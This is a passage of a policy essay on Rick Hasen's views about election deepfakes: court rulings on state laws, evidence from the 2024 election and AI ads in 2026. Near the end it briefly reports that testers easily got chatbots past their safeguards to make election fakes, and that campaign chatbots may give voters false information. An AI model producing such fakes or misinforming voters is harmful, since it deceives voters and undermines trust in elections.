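No comment by Hasen on either agency's proposal has turned up. His posts from May 26 to 29, the week after Rosenworcel's announcement, cover other subjects, such as New Jersey ballot layouts in *Rows and Columns, the County Line, and the ExpressVote XL* (2024). His June 1 post on advertising, *You Think You Know How Misinformation Spreads* (2024), is a long excerpt from a *Wired* article by Steven Brill about how automated ad sales send big companies' money to disinformation sites. Hasen tagged it "cheap speech" and added no view of his own.

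Another contributor to the blog, the law professor Spencer Overton, covered AI soon after the FCC released its full text. The posts by Overton and Muller (2024) from July 31 to August 2 include Overton's links to a study of state deepfake laws and to recommendations for AI developers.

The posts by Hasen and Muller (2024) from September 18 to 20 do not mention the FEC's decision. On the 18th, Hasen linked to a Bloomberg Law story about a lawsuit against California's new deepfake laws, again without comment. Two hours earlier, he had written that a federal court's decision to reject a challenge to a Minnesota law "seems right". That law prohibits materially false statements made with intent to prevent someone from voting. His reason was procedural, that the plaintiffs had not met the heavy burden of a facial challenge, which asks a court to throw out a whole law instead of one use of it.

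### The constitutional argument for labels

The best precedent for a labelling rule is *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). The decision freed corporations and unions to spend money on elections, but eight of the nine justices also upheld rules requiring sponsors of certain political ads to identify themselves. The Court reasoned that disclosure stops nobody from speaking and helps voters "give proper weight to different speakers and messages". Weintraub quoted that passage to Rosenworcel, and the FCC relied on the decision's statement that disclosure is "a less restrictive alternative to more comprehensive regulations of speech".

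The choice of precedent affects how strictly a judge reviews the law. Disclosure rules like those in *Citizens United* need a substantial connection to an important government interest. A law that restricts speech because of its content usually faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive because the state must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. The FCC argued that its proposal would pass any test, and also that judges are more lenient about broadcasting. The second argument would not apply to a law for websites.

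In *Citizens United*, the Court upheld rules requiring ads to name their sponsors, which lets voters know who is trying to persuade them. An AI label is somewhat different because it discloses how an ad was made. That matters a great deal if the ad shows an opponent giving a confession he never gave, but hardly at all if AI translated the candidate's own speech. A label required only on fakes of real people would therefore be easier to defend under *Citizens United* than the FCC's broad one.

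By August 2024, eleven states had laws on deepfakes in political ads and other campaign messages, according to the Federal Register. By the end of 2025, more than two dozen did. Many of these laws forbid deceptive deepfakes near an election unless they carry a disclaimer, a design that has done badly in court.

### California's two laws

Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", made a parody video of Kamala Harris that imitated her voice. Governor Gavin Newsom responded that manipulating a voice this way "should be illegal" (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). In September 2024 California enacted AB 2839, which let people sue those who posted or reposted certain election deepfakes and required labels on satire and parody. A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block some deceptive election content and label other content. Kohls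 sued over both laws, and the satirical website The Babylon Bee and Elon Musk's company X joined the challenge.

In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Mendez (2025) struck down both the ban and the label requirement in AB 2839 under the First Amendment. The judge accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes but held that it had not used the least restrictive means. Almost anyone could file a complaint, which invited malicious lawsuits. The required label was so large that it would have filled the screen in many videos, as the conservative blog Legal Insurrection describes in *California’s “Deepfake” Election Ad Ban Is Unconstitutional, Federal Court Rules* (2025).

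The objection to the label's size is easy to fix. Mendez's other objection, that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke", is harder for Hasen because he wanted jokes labelled along with everything else. If a law exempts satire, an official has to decide what counts as satire, and if it doesn't, Mendez's objection applies. Hasen could answer that a small "altered" in the corner of a video harms a joke much less than a full-screen warning, but that would not satisfy a judge who took Mendez's sentence literally.

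AB 2655 was closer to Hasen's proposal because it put duties on platforms, and it failed for a different reason. Mendez ruled in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) that the law conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that generally bars treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. That ruling struck down both the blocking and labelling duties without deciding the free speech question. Mendez's reading leaves any exception for labels to Congress, which could make one because Section 230 is an ordinary statute.

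### Hawaii's law

Hawaii's Act 191 banned the reckless distribution of deceptive deepfakes in ads about candidates or ballot questions, from February of each election year until the general election. A disclaimer made the ad legal, but on a video the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. Anyone who had altered an existing recording also had to cite the original. In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down the law in a suit by The Babylon Bee. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* reproduces much of the opinion.

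Park applied strict scrutiny because the law punished speech that merely risked harming a candidate, while defamation and fraud usually require actual harm. She also found the law too vague, since speakers would have to guess how officials would judge that risk. She struck down the ban and, with it, the disclaimer, which was only a way to avoid the ban. She did not have to decide whether Hawaii could require a modest label if it did not threaten to punish the ad itself.

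Her main reason was that the state had other options, including counterspeech. Hawaii's expert said that deepfakes are realistic and memorable, and spread too fast for corrections to catch up. The plaintiffs' expert replied that written misinformation does this too, and that crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces its spread. Strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the state, so evenly matched experts were enough for the plaintiffs to win. The evidence that counterspeech works is weaker than the result suggests. Cooksey recalls that in 1950 the staff of Senator Joseph McCarthy circulated a composite photograph of Senator Millard Tydings with a former Communist Party leader. People quickly recognised it as a fake, but Tydings still lost his re-election, though he may well have lost without the photograph.

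As one alternative to the deepfake law, the plaintiffs suggested a government database or committee to flag deceptive content. That would avoid compelled speech, but it would create the official judge of truth that Hasen has warned about since 2020. Their better suggestion was Hawaii's existing ban on knowingly false information about the "time, date, place, or means of voting", which they presented as less restrictive. It is very close to Hasen's other remedy, a ban on lies about voting mechanics. The state had no direct answer to this suggestion.

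### Minnesota's law

Minnesota's law is still in force. It makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election or a party's nominating convention, if the person knows it is fake and intends to harm a candidate or influence the result. Because the law bans these deepfakes rather than requiring labels, on its face it looks harder to defend than the laws that courts struck down.

Kohls and a Republican state legislator, Mary Franson, sued to block Minnesota's ban. In February 2026 a federal appeals panel declined to block the law while the case continues, according to a news story that a forum user reposted, RandySF (2026), in *Minnesota law restricting deepfakes close to elections holds up in federal court*. That decision did not uphold the law. X also sued, and the trial judge put its constitutional claims on hold to wait for the Kohls appeal, according to internetcases' *Court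 gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino dismissed X's claim under Section 230 because the company lacked standing, meaning a concrete enough injury to sue over, according to FindLaw. She did not rule on the First Amendment question, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

No comment by Hasen on the final rulings in California or Hawaii, or on the Minnesota deepfake cases, has turned up either.

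### Why the NetChoice cases matter

In 2024, Hasen wrote about a related question, whether platforms may moderate content as they choose. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large platforms remove or demote posts, and NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, challenged them. Hasen wrote about the dispute for Slate in February, in "The Biggest Supreme Court Case Nobody Seems to Be Talking About", and again on July 1, the day the Court decided *Moody v. NetChoice*, in "The First Amendment Just Dodged an Enormous Bullet at the Supreme Court". The second headline is consistent with his earlier opposition to both laws.

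The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not properly analysed the laws' full range of uses. But a majority also explained that a platform's choices in selecting and arranging posts for its main feed are expression protected by the First Amendment, and that a state may not override them to get what it considers a better balance of views. Neither law was about AI, but if Texas could have forced Facebook to carry posts against its will, Facebook's freedom to remove a deepfake or put a warning on it would also have been in doubt. With the federal proposals stalled and state laws failing in court, voluntary labels were the most likely to reach online voters.

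*Moody* also makes Hasen's mandatory label harder to defend. If a platform's decisions about what to show are its own speech, a law that orders it to mark certain videos "altered" interferes with that speech, and the government has to justify doing so. The newsletter aiforlawyers, in *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota*, connects the decision to X's suit against Minnesota's ban. Hasen had argued that his label would survive as a factual disclosure by a business, and *Moody* does not rule that out. But the decision protects platforms that refuse to label deepfakes as well as those that want to, and X has challenged two states' deepfake laws in court.

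## Whether deepfakes disrupted the 2024 election

Americans voted in November 2024 without a federal labelling rule for AI in political ads, and the wave of deceptive deepfakes that many experts had feared did not come. Hasen had mostly feared a loss of trust, so the absence of that wave does not settle whether his worries were misplaced.

### What Hasen expected

On January 25, 2024, four days after the fake Biden robocall, Politico published an essay by Hasen under the headline "The 2024 Election Will Be Fair. People Still Won't Believe It". Editors usually write headlines, but this one fits his earlier arguments. In an earlier post on his Election Law Blog, he imagined Jody Hice, a Republican who had made false claims about the 2020 result, running Georgia's elections in 2024. Even if Hice ran them fairly, Hasen asked, why would Democrats believe him when he reported that Trump had won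 the state? Hasen's Safeguarding Democracy Project similarly warned in its 2023 report, quoted by News From The States, that people could no longer take public acceptance of election results for granted.

In Hasen's Georgia example, an official with a record of false claims is enough to make voters doubt an honest count, even if nobody is deceived by a fake recording.

No forecast by Hasen specifically about AI in the 2024 campaign has turned up. On May 20, 2024, he linked to a *New York Times* article about chatbots and disinformation. On June 25, he linked to a prediction by Renée DiResta, who studies online disinformation, in her essay "This Election Will Be Grim".

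### What he wrote about in the autumn

By October, Hasen was paying far more attention to Elon Musk than to AI. MSNBC published his "Two Big Questions Raised by Elon Musk's Trumpian Transformation of X" on October 14, and two days later Slate ran his piece on whether Musk had broken the law against bribing voters. Of the ten notices UCLA Law posted about Hasen's commentary and press appearances between October 5 and 17, four concern Musk and none mentions AI.

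His blog had a similar balance. Of the posts by Stephanopoulos and Hasen from September 26 and 27, only the one on the robocall fine has a headline about AI. In other posts, Hasen linked to reports that a Wisconsin congressman had falsely suggested a city clerk was lying about absentee ballots, and that Michigan's Republican chairman was already warning that Democrats would "steal some votes". These links are weak evidence of his opinions, but they show which false claims he thought his readers should know about, most of which came from politicians speaking under their own names.

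### What researchers counted

Tuquero (2024) concluded in *Not the AI election*, a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that "the anticipated avalanche of AI-driven misinformation never materialized." Daniel Schiff, a technology policy researcher at Purdue University, told PolitiFact that there had been no "massive eleventh hour campaign" to mislead voters about polling places. He thought such misinformation was unlikely to have decided the presidential race, at least.

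Schiff and two Purdue colleagues had been collecting political deepfakes in a database, which *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes. They treat each fake as an incident, much as safety researchers log AI failures, and code its features, including its apparent purpose. Most of the incidents were satire, followed by attempts to damage someone's reputation and then entertainment, according to PolitiFact, which gave no totals. A later analysis of the same database, which its researchers summarised in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* for Tech Policy Press, also found that deceptive fakes were only a fraction of those in circulation, even around elections.

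The coding relies on judging what counts as satire, which Hasen had said nobody could do reliably. A parody can also fool people once someone reposts it without its caption, so more deepfakes may have misled somebody than were made to mislead.

Other counts support the same conclusion. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* assembled 231 deepfake images, videos and audio clips that circulated on social media between May and December 2024. Deepfake activity, likes and comments all spiked before major election events. This suggests that the makers or their audiences were following the news calendar, but it does not show that anyone changed their vote. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examined elections worldwide and found that half of the AI uses were not deceptive, and that people could have made the deceptive content cheaply without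 AI.

Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms around the 2024 elections. This figure is self-reported and leaves out anything the fact-checkers didn't rate, and they were most likely to miss the most convincing fakes. Still, the true share would have to be many times higher for AI content to be a major part of the misinformation.

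### False stories that needed no AI

Trump and his running mate, JD Vance, made the campaign's most famous false claim, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets. AI images of threatened animals then spread widely online. The images may have helped keep the story going, but the two candidates had already told the lie to a national audience.

About two weeks before election day, a video appeared to show someone destroying ballots marked for Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. In *What Does it Mean to Ensure Election Integrity in 2024?*, Jurecic and Lostri (2024) describe how quickly county officials responded. The ballots were fake, but the video was staged, not a deepfake. Another staged video featured a woman who falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run crash. Analysts tied it to a Russian network they call Storm-1516, which used similar methods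 in videos about voting in Pennsylvania and Georgia. In late September, the US intelligence office that tracks foreign influence said AI had not "revolutionized" such operations.

Misleading claims could also spread without video. Trump said repeatedly that Democrats were bringing in immigrants to vote illegally, and by October more than half of Americans told pollsters they were worried about noncitizens voting. Hasen has often pointed out that there is little evidence for this claim. He says that after Trump alleged that three to five million noncitizens had voted in 2016, investigators looked into perhaps 30 cases nationwide.

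Before the election, Kate Starbird, a misinformation researcher who later appeared on Hasen's podcast, told The Fulcrum that misinformation sometimes involves false evidence such as deepfakes, but more often involves a misleading interpretation of real events. The News Literacy Project's *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*, which drew on 941 pieces of false election content, likewise treats real photographs taken out of context as a standard tool of misinformation, alongside edited and AI-generated pictures.

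Schiff offered another explanation for the low numbers, crediting bans, detection tools and public warnings. OpenAI and Meta said their systems had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates. But those requests were not necessarily attempts to deceive, since plenty of people just want a silly picture of a politician. PolitiFact also found that Meta's image generator readily made pictures that supported the pet-eating story. And a foreign network that could afford actors could presumably have found an AI tool without restrictions. The precautions probably stopped some fakes, but the ease of lying without AI seems the better explanation. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, also conclude that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI in 2024.

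### What the counts cannot show

Researchers can only count fakes that somebody notices and reports, so they may never learn of some calls, text messages or posts in closed groups. Just after the election, Hasen linked to a *New York Times* report about racist texts telling Black people in at least nine states to report for slavery. That campaign became public because recipients complained. People might not have reported a fake call that gave the wrong polling place in a plausible voice.

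Small effects on turnout are nearly impossible to detect, even when the fake is public. If one in a hundred of the 9,581 fake Biden calls had kept someone at home, New Hampshire would have lost about 96 votes, too few to distinguish from ordinary variation in turnout. A loss that size would not swing a presidential election, but it could matter in a close local race, and it would matter to the people kept from voting.

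A list of deepfakes also leaves out cases of the liar's dividend, in which people dismiss real material as fake. Trump falsely said that a montage of his gaffes, released by the Lincoln Project, an anti-Trump group, was AI-generated. He said the same of a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally near Detroit. When CNN reported that Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, had written offensive comments on a pornography forum, Robinson blamed AI. An expert told a local television station that what Robinson described would be "nearly impossible".

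Hasen had warned about this tactic in 2020, and he was right that politicians would try it. He had also expected voters to believe the denials more readily, but these examples don't show that they did. Robinson lost his race by a wide margin, and many people at the Harris rally had taken their own pictures of the crowd.

### Hasen's verdict after the election

About a week after the vote, Hasen appeared on a podcast from the UC National Center for Free Speech and Civic Engagement (2024). The host, Michelle Deutchman, noted that many people had predicted "the AI election" and asked how disinformation had played out. Hasen's answer was about the owners of the platforms and did not mention AI.

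Hasen said that in 2020 Facebook had labelled or demoted some of Trump's false claims about the election, and Twitter had employed teams to fight disinformation. By 2024, he said, Meta had "essentially" withdrawn from politics and did little to police falsehoods. He attributed this partly to fear, because Trump had threatened Mark Zuckerberg with prison. He thought X was much worse, because Musk had dismissed the safety team and then become "an active disseminator" of false claims. Even so, Hasen did not want the government to stop Musk. He compared Musk to a newspaper owner and hoped that users would leave X.

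Hasen's account fits the evidence on deepfakes fairly well. Herbert Chang, a social scientist at Dartmouth College, told PolitiFact that accounts with large followings use AI less, and someone with Musk's audience can spread a false claim by typing it. But Hasen offered no measure of how many people Musk persuaded. If the lack of proven effects on votes is a reason to play down deepfakes, it is also a reason to be cautious about X's influence.

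On the podcast, Hasen also returned to the difference between holding a fair election and getting people to trust it. He saw no evidence of large-scale cheating in 2024, so the first half of the Politico headline held up, but the second half, about public trust, mostly did not. *AI and the 2024 Election Part III*, from the free-market think tank R Street, reports that the share of voters who thought the election was run well rose from 59 percent in 2020 to 88 percent in 2024.

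Most of that increase came from Republicans, whose candidate had won. Hasen said that the expected attacks on the result "fell by the wayside" because Trump won, and that people on the losing side have tended to trust results less since at least 2000. He noticed a small rise in conspiracy theories on the left, and on November 9 he linked to a story by the journalist Taylor Lorenz about election fraud theories spreading among liberals on Meta's Threads. Nobody can know what the 88 percent figure would have been if Trump had narrowly lost. The figure also measures trust in election administration, so it is weak evidence of whether people trust recordings and news reports, the subject of Hasen's lemons argument.

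He returned to AI in 2025, mainly to ask about its future effects. The description of his January interview with the social media expert Katie Harbath, *The Present and Future of Social Media, Politics, and Elections* (2025), includes the question "How might AI change everything?" In April he hosted Starbird and two other scholars of online politics, Alice Marwick and Joshua Tucker, for *Combatting False Election Information* (2025). Its description includes the questions of how false information and content moderation had changed in 2024, and whether generative AI would change campaigns "in 2028 and beyond".

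### The 2026 midterms

AI reached mainstream political advertising sooner than that. In October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, said it had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the figures in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project said its estimate was "almost certainly" too low because AI is difficult to detect. Most of the ads came from Republican campaigns and put Democratic opponents in invented scenes, according to Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026), published by the left-wing site Truthout.

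These figures measure spending on AI ads, not deception. One ad showed James Fishback, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, hosting a party where Iranian leaders attacked a Star of David with scimitars. Few viewers could have mistaken that for news footage. A viewer might more easily believe an ad in which the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughs at cards reading "Death to America". Much of the AI content carried no disclosure.

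A deepfake ad in the Texas contest between Ken Paxton and James Talarico also drew attention. Walker (2026) reported on it for Axios in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* and found experts worried that voters would begin to doubt what was real as well as fall for fakes. Hasen wrote something very similar in 2020.

Los Angeles County's registrar reported that, during California's June primary, people used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting and support claims of fraud. The Bucks County hoaxers had faked similar evidence with props. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, write that election officials now worry less about fake candidate ads than about fake evidence of this kind. Hasen's proposed ban on lies about voting mechanics would not cover the altered footage, because the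 footage gives no voting instructions. His "altered" label would cover it if platforms could detect the change.

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a voting rights and policy institute, tested popular AI chatbots on common election falsehoods, such as rigged voting machines. The chatbots consistently disputed the conspiracy theories. But Ahmed (2026) reported in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most still could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. Specialised detectors may do better, but many voters are more likely to ask a chatbot.

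The center also tried to get six models to produce fakes, and Norden and Harris (2026), in *The Second AI Election*, describe how easily testers got around the safeguards. Follow-up tests in October found the same problem. This weakens the case for relying on company precautions, which Schiff had credited in 2024. The tests didn't measure how many people made such images on their own, or who believed them. Misinformation can do harm even if it changes no votes. Lawrence Norden, one of the center's researchers, said in Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, some of it involving AI.

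Some of the newer uses of AI involve no fake recording. In October, OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published the stories. This resembles the "cheap speech" that Hasen described in his 2022 book. Campaigns have also begun to use chatbots to talk with voters. Bayar (2026) warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that these chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the campaign does not endorse. Since the conversations are private, a public database of deepfakes would not include them.

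Searches found no comment by Hasen on AI in the 2026 midterms and no post-election review of deepfakes comparable to PolitiFact's. The evidence so far, nearly all of it from before the vote, shows that campaigns used far more AI than in 2024 and that chatbots' safeguards remained weak. It does not show how many voters the fakes deceived, or whether they made people trust real evidence less.
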